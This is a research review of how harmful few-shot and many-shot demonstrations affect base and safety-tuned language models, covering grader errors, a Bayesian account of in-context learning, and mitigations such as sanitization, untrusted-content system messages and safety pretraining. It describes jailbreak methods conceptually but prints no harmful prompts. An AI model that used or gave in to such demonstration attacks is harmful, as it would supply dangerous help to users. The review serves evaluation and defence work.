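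Separate scores help only if the grader correctly identifies useless replies. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant and useful. They tested nearly 20 graders on harmful replies mixed with refusals, off-topic text, repetitions of the request and empty promises to help.

One GPT-based grader with a scale from 1 to 5 gave an average of 4.66 to replies that merely repeated the request. It gave only 4.01 to one set of harmful answers, which began with a refusal and then complied. Base models often fail by repeating the request, so this grader could make a base model that failed to answer look extremely dangerous. The grader from StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose grading instructions count irrelevant or unspecific replies as refusals, gave repetitions an average of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

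Incoherent text causes a similar error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, however, the grader apparently counted useless replies from base models as fairly safe. The error can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on the grader, and published scores are hard to correct.

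This makes the relevance score of 3.93 for Llama 2 7B a little uncertain. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to give refusals and off-topic replies a 1, but didn't specify how to score replies that repeat the request. They describe one of the model's replies without demonstrations as full of redundant and extraneous text. If GPT-4 scored such replies too high, the model complied less without demonstrations than 3.93 suggests, and the demonstrations raised compliance more. The team checked the grading by revising the instructions until people approved of 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations, but this is weaker evidence than showing that its grades match human grades on new replies.

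Another problem is that a model may copy text from harmful demonstrations. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a grader looking only for harmful content can't distinguish a new answer from text copied from the prompt. Such a grader wouldn't flag text copied from harmless demonstrations, so comparing the two kinds of demonstration would exaggerate the effect of the harmful ones.

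*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human labels on 400 replies. The best, JADES, splits each request into parts and scores them separately. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates the answer, reached 89.5%. The weakest two ask a model for a single overall verdict. But JADES comes from the same work as this set of replies, and all the replies came from tuned models. How well these graders would do on a base model's output is still unknown.

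### What a sound comparison needs

The choice of grader can reverse a comparison between two models. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight graders to the same replies from two Llama chat models. According to human labels, 4.2% of attacks succeeded against the older model and 5.0% against the newer one, a difference well within chance. One grader gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, which made the newer model look safer, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which made the older one look safer.

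Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are measuring a model's obedience to the request or the harm its answer could cause, check the grader against a small set of human labels, and use more than one grader when comparing models. For base models, that set should include repetitions, invented questions and text copied from demonstrations, because a grader that agrees with human labels on a chat model's tidy replies may still misjudge these outputs.

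The prompt format also has to stay the same across conditions, apart from the demonstrations. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that a trivial change in punctuation and spacing moved the Olmo 3 base model's rate of harmful answers between 0.2% and 42.4%. If the demonstrations in one condition also change the format, the format could have a larger effect than the content.

A prompted base model can be compared with a tuned model that has safety measures or with one that doesn't. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model both with and without its safety measures. The version without them should not refuse anything. Many developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so they have no such version unless they make a helpful-only model.

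The chat models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned to comply are a weak substitute for a helpful-only model. Their relevance scores for the three Llama 2 sizes were 3.92, 3.28 and 3.14, no higher than the scores of the base models with only a template. They probably still refused some requests, and perhaps the larger ones kept more of their safety tuning. Outperforming them therefore doesn't show that a prompted base model matches a model that never refuses. Bowen and colleagues found similar problems in developers' own tests. Models that Meta had described as "without guardrails" still refused requests, and Anthropic hadn't said how often its "low-refusal" models refused.

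A better comparison would use one pretrained model in several versions. The numbers below are invented.

| Version | Complies | Average quality of compliant answers (0–100) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, template only | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Base model with demonstrations | 70% | 45 | 31.5 |
| Helpful-only model | 98% | 75 | 73.5 |
| Safety-tuned model | 4% | 75 | 3 |

In this example, the demonstrations triple the product, more by improving the answers than by raising compliance. But the result is still less than half of the helpful-only model's. Without that model for comparison, a tester might mistake 31.5 for the limit of what the pretrained model knows. The difference between the helpful-only and safety-tuned versions shows how much refusal training lowers the product on plain requests.

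If no helpful-only model is available, a test of knowledge can partly replace it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves but indicate dangerous knowledge, and takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. This works well for base models because it requires only next-token probabilities, not the ability to hold a conversation. The test doesn't show whether the model could turn that knowledge into a usable answer.

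### Later comparisons

No one seems to have directly repeated the 2024 comparison on newer base models. Dai and Patel tested harmful demonstrations more systematically in 2026, but only on tuned models. Two other studies from 2026 compared the base and tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B, though neither was about demonstrations.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that 39.0% of the base model's answers to one set of harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 3.9% for the tuned version meant for ordinary instructions and 7.6% for the one that reasons before it answers. On a second set, the rates were 35.4%, 9.8% and 15.3%, respectively. The gap between the base and tuned versions is still large, at least for this model.

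They also tested versions of Olmo that its developers had trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning, each for a particular purpose. On the first set of requests, the general-use version gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time, well above the base model's rate, while the instruction-following version did so 10.3% of the time. Tuning can evidently make a base model more or less compliant with harmful requests, so anyone comparing "the base model" with "the tuned model" needs to specify what the tuning was for.

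The other study, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), is much smaller, with 20 test items and 840 replies from each model. With neutral wording, the base model gave harmful help in about 20% of replies and refused in about 26%, while the tuned model gave harmful help in 6% and refused in 48%. More than half of the base model's replies did neither, so counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance would have put its compliance rate at about 74% instead of 20%.

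The results also depended on the grader. When Burnat and Davidson had Llama Guard grade the same replies, its agreement with their main grader was moderate at best and, for one model, worse than chance. They attribute this to a difference in what was graded, since the main grader assessed whether the model helped with the harmful task, while Llama Guard assessed whether the text contained unsafe material.

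## Do harmful demonstrations erase the gap between base and safety-tuned models?

Harmful demonstrations narrow the gap in some models, but there is little evidence that they erase it. That evidence is mainly a theory about in-context learning and a test of one pair of models, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. According to the theory, safety tuning delays the effect of harmful demonstrations but doesn't prevent it. Newer tuned models respond less uniformly than the theory suggests. Some comply much more often after harmful demonstrations, while one barely changes.

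### What a model can infer from the examples

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and predicting it well requires picking up clues about which kind wrote each passage. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

A harmful demonstration is then evidence about which character is answering. An unscrupulous assistant is much more likely than a careful one to have written such an answer, so each further demonstration makes the unscrupulous character more probable. This could explain why a few examples affect the reply to a request that none of them mentions.

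Arora and colleagues apply the same Bayesian reasoning to tasks instead of characters. Safety tuning might only lower the probability that the model initially gives to harmful compliance, or it might also change what the model has learned about the task itself, which would be harder for a prompt to undo. Arora and colleagues derived a formula for telling the two apart.

### Deriving the law

Suppose only two speakers are possible, one who complies with harmful requests (+) and one who doesn't (−). Their prior probabilities are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, which add up to 1. Their probabilities of producing a given harmful demonstration are P⁺ and P⁻.

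The derivation treats all n demonstrations as identical and independent. Their joint probability is therefore (P⁺)ⁿ under one speaker and (P⁻)ⁿ under the other. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior, meaning the probability of the compliant speaker after the demonstrations D, is

p(+ | D) = ρ⁺(P⁺)ⁿ / [ρ⁺(P⁺)ⁿ + ρ⁻(P⁻)ⁿ]

The expression for the other speaker has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other leaves

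p(+ | D) / p(− | D) = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (P⁺/P⁻)ⁿ

Real demonstrations vary in length and in how much they reveal. To allow for this, Arora and colleagues multiply n by a constant K, the efficiency of in-context learning, which they fit to the data. This gives

posterior odds = prior odds × (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn)

The law predicts the next answer by averaging P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by the posterior probability of each speaker. As demonstrations accumulate, the probability of the demonstrated behaviour therefore levels off at P⁺, which may be well below 1.

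In an invented example with K = 1 and P⁺/P⁻ = 3, each demonstration triples the odds of the compliant speaker. The base model's prior for this speaker is 0.30, and tuning cuts it to 0.001 without changing anything else.

| Demonstrations | Posterior, base model | Posterior, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.42 |
| 8 | above 0.999 | 0.87 |
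| 9 | above 0.999 | 0.95 |

The base model's prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Three demonstrations multiply them by 27, which gives odds of 11.6 and a probability of 0.92. The same three demonstrations raise the tuned model's probability only to 0.03, and it takes nine to raise it above 0.92. The measured gap between the models is therefore large with three demonstrations and very small with nine.

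Tuning that lowers only the prior therefore delays the behaviour without removing it, and the delay grows slowly as the prior falls. If the prior were another thousand times lower, at one in a million, the tuned model would need 15 demonstrations instead of nine. Lowering the ratio would have a much larger effect. If tuning had lowered the prior to 0.001 and also cut the ratio from 3 to 1.1, the model would need 99 demonstrations, and at a ratio of 1 no number would be enough.

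### An earlier proof

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) had already proved a more general result of this kind in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treated a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, where the starting weight of the ill-behaved component corresponds to the prior. They proved that for any weight above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost exactly like the ill-behaved component. Under a further assumption, text placed at the start of the prompt to prevent this offers only limited protection. URIAL's rules and refusal demonstration would be text of this sort.

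The proof assumes that the two components stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved one adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence. It also allows a prompt of any length. A real model has a limited context window, and later sentences may add less evidence than earlier ones, so the proof doesn't establish whether a prompt that fits in the window can make a particular tuned model misbehave. It does explain why reducing a behaviour is weaker protection than removing it.

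### Small models with known priors

Arora and colleagues first tested their law on models trained from scratch, the largest with 114 million parameters. The artificial training text came in equal shares from five random processes, each with its own statistical patterns, and each process counted as a task. A demonstration was a short sequence of symbols from one process, and the test measured how much probability the model gave to the correct last symbol.

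Artificial text is useful because its true priors are known. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been, and longer demonstrations generally gave a higher K. Both results suggest that the fitted values are meaningful.

The team then tuned the models on text from only one of the five processes and tried to bring back the other four with demonstrations. A little supervised tuning strongly shifted the prior towards the favoured process but left the model's knowledge of the others mostly intact, so demonstrations could still bring them back. More tuning eroded that knowledge too. Larger models needed more tuning before demonstrations could no longer bring the other processes back.

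Preference tuning, by contrast, changed the model's knowledge of all five processes. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred output more likely relative to the other. It made even the favoured process's correct symbols less likely, and the law fitted worse as the tuning went on. So the idea that tuning changes only the prior fairly describes light supervised tuning in very small models, but it describes preference tuning poorly. Developers of chat models often use preference data as well, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

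### Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning

Arora and colleagues compared real models on six sets of questions: two on reasoning, three on undesirable personality traits such as narcissism, and one on harmful requests. For each set, they built 50 long prompts and measured how the probability of the demonstrated behaviour changed with the number of demonstrations. Tuning had lowered the prior of all four undesirable behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the posterior came close to its maximum in both the base and tuned models. They concluded that tuning "merely modifies the prior".

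The values that they fitted to the curves don't fully support this.

| Fitted value | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: efficiency (K) | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Harmful requests: final level (P⁺) | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Personality traits: efficiency (K) | 0.11–0.16 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Personality traits: final level (P⁺) | 0.53–0.63 | 0.98–1.00 |

On harmful requests, the tuned model's curve levels off at less than half the height of the base model's. If tuning had changed only the prior, the two columns would be about the same. The posterior saturates in both models, but a large gap remains in the probability of the behaviour.

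On the personality traits, the tuned model overtook the base model. The questions had yes-or-no answers, and the base model's final level was not far above chance, while the tuned model almost always gave the demonstrated answer. The tuned model was generally better at learning from demonstrations, and the base model got worse in long prompts. Developers normally want good in-context learning, but here it made the tuned model easier to influence.

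The drop from 0.85 to 0.39 on harmful requests is hard to interpret because the team measured only the probability of one fixed opening phrase from a compliant answer. A tuned model could comply using different words, or start with that phrase and then give nothing useful.

### How well does the law fit?

Other curves fit the data about as well. Arora and colleagues compared their law with three alternatives on seven tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.8% for a power law. Neither of those two involves a prior or a speaker, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is doing anything like Bayesian inference. The team says it hasn't proved this.

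The averages also combine question sets with very different errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian law's error was about 2% on the personality traits and 19% on harmful requests. The error on harmful requests was 35% for the 405-billion-parameter model and 121% for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the quantity itself. The alternatives mostly did no better. All of these curves are least reliable on harmful requests, the behaviour that safety researchers would most like to predict.

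The Bayesian law did better at extrapolation. When the team fitted each curve to the first 5% of the synthetic data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the smallest error, 4.9%, followed by the power law at 6.2%. If this result also held for real models, the law would be useful for estimating the effect of a long prompt from a short one.

### Later demonstrations may count for less

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, kept the prior but let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations, N:

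log posterior odds = log prior odds + γN^(1−α)

Here γ is the strength of the first demonstration, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly strength declines over later demonstrations. With α = 0, the formula is the same as the one above.

This correction makes a low prior more valuable. In the invented case, with α set to 0.5, the base model needs nine demonstrations instead of three to reach 0.92, and the tuned model needs 73 instead of nine. The tuned model's delay relative to the base model grows from six demonstrations to 64, which is still finite but could easily be longer than a context window allows.

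Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They also steered the models' activations, which in their account changes the prior. On data not used to fit the formula, its predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones. The formula also predicted the crossover point, where the demonstrated trait becomes more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

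These figures are impressive, but they come from an easy case. A yes-or-no question has only two answers, the formula was fitted to averages over many prompts, and none of the questions asked for harmful help. The team tested no base models, so the results can't show whether tuning changes γ or α as well as the prior.

### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

If demonstrations work as evidence about the speaker, the same harmful text should have little effect when someone else clearly wrote it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight harmful answers on risky investments or extreme sports, presented either as answers the assistant had given or as documents to consult. They then asked unrelated questions and counted how often the replies were misaligned, for example by giving reckless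 personal advice.

When the harmful answers appeared as the assistant's own, this rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for investments and 31.6 points higher for sports than when the same answers appeared as documents, where it stayed below 1%. All ten samples of harmful answers showed the gap in both subjects. In a further test, the prompt asked the model to continue in the manner of the text. The misalignment rate was 54.3% when the text was harmful and zero when it was harmless text of the same length. The effect thus required both harmful content and a reason to treat it as behaviour to continue.

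The speaker account predicts this, but Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction following does too. A model that follows instructions to imitate a text will behave badly if the text is bad, without inferring anything about a character. Results from Grok 4.1 give the speaker account some support. Its misalignment rate reached 35.2% when harmful investment answers appeared as its own earlier replies, but stayed below 2% when they appeared as the output of a software tool, even though the request to carry on was the same. Gemini's rate was almost the same in both cases.

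Other results fit less well. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between the two presentations, and smaller open models from Qwen and Mistral showed no consistent gap even with 128 demonstrations. In Gemini, the gap for investments was largest with two to eight demonstrations and shrank in longer prompts because the model refused more often. But under either formula above, more demonstrations of the same kind can only increase the effect. Perhaps a long run of harmful answers is also evidence that someone is trying to manipulate the model, which a formula with two speakers leaves out.

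### Mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations

Long prompts of harmful demonstrations can make some safety-tuned models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Dai and Patel asked what such models learn from these demonstrations. Harmful and harmless demonstrations both show an assistant helping someone, so if the model learned only "this assistant helps", both kinds would have the same effect.

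Dai and Patel tested this on four tuned models with 1,404 harmful requests from three public test sets. They ran each request twice with different random demonstrations. Some tests fixed the total number of demonstrations, at up to 128, and varied the share that were harmful, while others added harmless demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones. They counted a reply as compliance unless a classifier marked it as a refusal, which is a safer assumption for tuned models than for base models.

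The baselines without demonstrations already varied a good deal.

| Tuned model | Compliance without demonstrations | Effect of adding harmless demonstrations to harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | Very slight increase |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | No clear effect |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | Decrease |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | Decrease |

The Llama figure is much higher than the 2% to 4% implied by the refusal rates for tuned Llama 3.1 8B in the earlier comparison of base models. This test used a broader set of requests, some of which may be less clearly harmful.

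When the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, Llama, Gemma and OLMo generally complied more often as the share of harmful ones rose. Dai and Patel fitted a logistic regression to the tests in which they added harmless demonstrations. In that fit, going from none to 31 harmless demonstrations roughly halves the odds of compliance in Llama and Gemma.

When Llama was given 64 demonstrations, 16 harmful and 48 harmless, it complied with harmful requests less often than with no demonstrations, by 10.5 percentage points. Its compliance was 7.0 points above the no-demonstration baseline when half the demonstrations were harmful, and 17.0 points above when three quarters were. Gemma's compliance increased much more, by about 34 to 42 points over its baseline across the same range of shares.

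Dai and Patel suggest that harmless demonstrations strengthen the impression of a helpful and harmless assistant. Under the law, a harmless demonstration would have a ratio slightly below 1 in Llama and Gemma, about 1 in OLMo, and slightly above 1 in GPT-OSS. The law can therefore fit all four results, but it predicted none of them, so they are a weak test of it.

Dai and Patel found the same trends whether the harmless demonstrations were general conversation, harmless questions that sound alarming, or harmful requests rewritten to be harmless. The models evidently responded to whether the assistant had helped with something harmful, not just to alarming words or the length of the examples.

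The order of the demonstrations affected compliance even when their number and the harmful share stayed the same. Rearranging 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations changed compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The simple law can't explain this because it multiplies ratios, and their product is the same in any order.

### Form and compliance can come apart

Dai and Patel found that tuned models can copy the form of the demonstrated answers without copying the decision about whether to help, or the reverse. They began every demonstrated answer with the neutral label "Answer:" and checked whether the model copied it.

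With equal numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations, Llama copied the label in 86.9% of its refusals. Gemma copied almost nothing from the demonstrations when it refused. Its refusals seem to replace the whole reply, including any format it would otherwise have followed. A model can copy the format of the demonstrations without copying their compliance with harmful requests, so a tester who checked only the format could overestimate how much harm the demonstrations had done.

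### The model that hardly changed

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rarely complied throughout, even with 128 demonstrations. Changing the share of harmful demonstrations sometimes made a statistically significant difference to its compliance, but with so many replies, even a tiny difference can be significant. Rearranging the demonstrations changed its compliance by only one or two points. The model's consistently low compliance is the clearest evidence against the claim that harmful demonstrations always close the gap.

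The flat curve up to 128 demonstrations counts against the idea that tuning changes only the prior, though no finite test can rule out that more demonstrations would raise compliance. GPT-OSS complied with 10.3% of the requests without any demonstrations. If that were its prior for every request, and each demonstration tripled the odds, three demonstrations would have raised compliance to about 76%. The prior surely differs between requests, and the 10.3% may consist of mild ones that the model would always answer. For the rest, either the prior is extremely low or each demonstration has very little weight. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model to resist long prompts of harmful demonstrations, which would probably affect the weight as well as the prior.

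The size of the gap is unknown in all four of these cases because no base version was tested in the same way. A full answer would require giving a base model and its tuned version the same harmful demonstrations, in increasing numbers, and judging their replies. Arora and colleagues tested a base model and its tuned version but did not judge the replies. Dai and Patel did judge replies, though not from such a pair.

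### Which stage of tuning makes the difference?

OLMo's developers published checkpoints from several stages of tuning, so Dai and Patel could compare them. After supervised tuning alone, adding harmless demonstrations to 32 harmful ones raised compliance with harmful requests. The model apparently generalised from being helpful on ordinary questions to being helpful on harmful ones. This effect disappeared after DPO and didn't return after the final stage of reinforcement learning, which lowered compliance further.

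This agrees with the synthetic experiments, where supervised tuning mostly changed the prior and DPO changed more. The agreement is limited evidence, because the synthetic models had no notion of harm and OLMo is only one family. DPO also came after supervised tuning and used different data, so the method may not be the cause. Still, "safety-tuned" clearly covers models that respond differently to the same demonstrations. Demonstrations might easily close the gap between a base model and a checkpoint that has had only supervised tuning, but they might not easily close the gap between the base model and the finished model.

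### Mitigations and their measured effect

Liu and colleagues tested a simple protection that doesn't change the model's weights. They added a system message (an operator instruction that takes priority over the user's text) that labeled the harmful material as untrusted evidence. Without the message, two types of attack on Gemini produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 40.0% to 56.2% of the time. With it, none of the 105 replies in each of the four conditions were misaligned. The team didn't test attacks designed to get around the message or attacks spread over several turns, so the result applies only to these fixed prompts.

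Further training can also make a tuned model more resistant to harmful demonstrations. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 more examples. Some were long prompts of bad demonstrations followed by an appropriate reply, and others were ordinary conversations. They also tested input sanitization, in which the operator strips the user's text of the special markers that show who is speaking. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the largest number of demonstrations, 28 for one test set and 48 for the others.

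| Test set | Neither | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Sanitization alone was enough to counter the demonstrations for harmful requests but not for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked so well partly because this fairly weak model couldn't follow a conversation without the usual markers. A stronger model might be able to, which would restore the demonstrations' effect.

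In 2024, Anil and colleagues reported that fine-tuning made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not change how quickly demonstrations raised their probability. In the Bayesian account, a lower prior would have this effect. Ackerman and Panickssery found that, in three of the four test sets, fine-tuning also stopped bad answers from becoming more likely as demonstrations were added. They attribute the difference to training examples in which the conversation used improvised markers. Without those examples, the protection didn't extend beyond the training set. Fine-tuning can therefore change how much weight each demonstration carries, if developers train for it specifically.

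In the remaining set, harmful requests set 1, the curve still rose slowly. Extrapolating from it, the team expected the fine-tuned model to start failing at around 256 demonstrations, about four times as many as fit in its 8,192-token window. On this set, the protection may again only delay failure, though by many demonstrations. Checking this would require testing models with larger windows at those lengths.

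The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and did equally well on a task that it could learn only from demonstrations. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance. In long ordinary conversations, however, Claude preferred the original model's reply in 53% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 22%, apparently mostly because of style. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to protect the model by steering its activations, but this either had no useful effect or interfered with ordinary in-context learning.

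An operator can use all of these measures on a model it hosts. They offer much less protection when the weights are public, because users can leave out the system message, skip the sanitization and undo the fine-tuning. If the developer has also published the base model, users can start from that, which never had safety tuning.

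## Can pretraining make a base model resist harmful demonstrations?

Someone who downloads a base model writes the whole prompt, including any demonstrations, and chooses the sampling method. Any protection therefore has to come from what the model learned in pretraining.

During pretraining, developers can teach a model to decline harmful requests, for example by adding refusals to the training text, or they can leave out text about a hazardous subject so that the model never learns it. Pretraining text can clearly teach refusal, because ordinary base models already refuse some harmful requests without anyone having planned it. It is much less certain whether such refusals would persist when the prompt is full of harmful demonstrations.

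### What the Bayesian account predicts

Under the Bayesian law, teaching a base model to decline lowers the odds it assigns to a compliant speaker before it sees any demonstrations. This only delays the effect of harmful demonstrations, unless the training also reduces how much each one raises those odds.

Removing knowledge from the training text leaves the model with fewer facts to answer with, though demonstrations may still get it to answer. Suppose a developer removed every mention of beekeeping. A few demonstrations about gardening would get the model to answer a question about moving a hive, probably in a clear and friendly paragraph, but the advice would be useless. If expected harm is compliance multiplied by answer quality, removing knowledge lowers the quality, whereas teaching refusal lowers compliance.

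The second approach also has a weakness, because a prompt can contain facts as well as examples of behaviour. If the user pasted in a page about moving hives, the model could use it.

### Teaching a base model to decline

*Safety Pretraining* tried the first approach on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The team scored web text for harm and had another model rewrite the milder harmful passages as educational text that explained the risks. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses, and then into articles about why the behaviour is wrong. The training text therefore contained many refusal demonstrations. The team also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful text and wrote SafeBeam, a decoding method that drops continuations likely to produce the tag.

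To test base models, the team rewrote known harmful requests as the openings of texts and measured how often a model continued them harmfully. An ordinary base model did so 44% of the time, and the safety-pretrained one 11%. The paper reports lower rates with and without the SafeBeam decoding method, but its discussion of the 11% doesn't specify which setting produced it. The setting matters for a published model because users can choose another decoding method.

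In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge text as it learned to generate it. They split each training document into short segments and inserted a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. After an unsafe verdict, they added an end-of-text marker so that the model would learn to stop there. This method, called safety reflection, cut the rate on the same benchmark of harmful openings from 9.89% to 2.92%. A variant that also included short hints linking one segment to the next lowered it to 1.01%.

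The final figures can't show which method is better. On the same benchmark, the ordinary model scored 44% in one study and 9.89% in Li and colleagues', which left their method less to remove. The studies also used different training data and possibly different graders.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the materials from *Safety Pretraining* and varied when training on them began. One model trained on them from the start. Two others started after training only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of their 600 billion tokens, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout. With ordinary decoding, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best. A later start also meant less safety material,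 so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate, but the model with the most material wasn't the safest under ordinary decoding.

Developers can also act after most of pretraining is over. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained finished Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 base models on about 200 million more tokens. The models generated this text themselves from a pool of 185,000 harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, a model set out the user's aim, the relevant facts and the likely consequences, then reasoned toward an answer or a refusal. Another model checked the results. Instead of openings, the tests used actual requests, including some that people had written to get around refusals.

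| Study | Base model | Test | Harmful without the method | Harmful with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Pretraining* | 1.7B | Harmful openings | 44% | 11% |
| Li and colleagues | 1.7B | Harmful openings | 9.89% | 2.92% (1.01% with hints) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | Harmful requests | 30.4% | 8.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Harmful requests | 34.1% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Harmful requests | 25.4% | 4.9% |
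| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Harmful requests | 31.3% | 10.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful requests | 41.4% | 5.9% |

The mid-trained models became safer without losing the ability to answer. The smallest Qwen3 model's average score on general tasks rose from 29.8 to 58.6, and the other models improved too. But about half of the training records used a chat template and ended in an answer or a refusal, much like ordinary tuning data, so it's debatable whether the results are still base models.

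### Would these gains survive demonstrations?

None of these four studies put harmful demonstrations in front of a base model in its main experiments.

The benchmark of harmful openings is at best a partial substitute for testing with few-shot demonstrations. Like a demonstration, an opening gives the model some evidence that it is continuing a harmful text, but it doesn't show an assistant complying or establish a pattern of questions and answers. A base model might also fail to continue an opening harmfully because it drifts off the subject, which good demonstrations would help to correct. A low rate of harmful continuations on this benchmark may therefore overstate how well the model would resist a few-shot prompt.

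These reductions look large in percentages, but a rough calculation suggests that a few demonstrations might cancel them. If the rates in the table were prior probabilities, each method would have cut the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 4 to 11. In *Safety Pretraining*, the odds fell from 44:56 to 11:89, a factor of about 6. If each demonstration tripled the odds, as in the earlier invented example, two or three would cancel any of these gains. The true multiplier is unknown and may be much smaller, and an average over many requests isn't really a prior.

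The calculation also assumes that pretraining changed only the prior. Reading many explanations of why certain acts are harmful might teach a model to treat a harmful demonstration as a reason for caution, which would bring the multiplier closer to 1. A single rate measured without demonstrations isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but measurements at several numbers of demonstrations could be.

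One result from Li and colleagues suggests that what a model learns in pretraining may not carry over to a different kind of text. They tuned several models to answer users, then fixed the first 20 characters of each reply to a harmful request so that the model seemed to have begun to comply. Without reflections in pretraining or tuning, the models went on to comply 64.2% of the time. Adding reflections only in pretraining did not lower the rate (65.5%), but adding them only in tuning lowered it to 17.7%, and adding them in both lowered it to 7.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the failure of pretraining alone to the difference between the pretraining text and the tuning data. A prompt of ordinary questions and answers also looks unlike the pretraining text, so the base model might stop judging itself there too, though nobody has tested this.

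### Leaving out hazardous knowledge

The clearest test with demonstrations comes from research on filtering pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter base models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents about biology that could be misused. Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A gentler version used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore documents that only looked suspicious. They then tested the models' knowledge with quiz questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

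On a multiple-choice version without demonstrations, the unfiltered model got 43.6% right and the model with the gentler filter got 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. To check whether the filtered model was just worse at multiple-choice tests, the team trained both models on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, which were also filtered. Each model improved by about two percentage points, so the gap remained. This matters for few-shot prompting because much of what demonstrations provide is familiarity with a format.

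The team then put 16 question-and-answer pairs before each test question. The filtered models still showed less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model did with the same kind of prompt. The demonstrations did not fully restore what the filter had removed, which is what the Bayesian account predicts. But the pairs were quiz questions, so the experiment didn't test whether harmful demonstrations can overcome a refusal.

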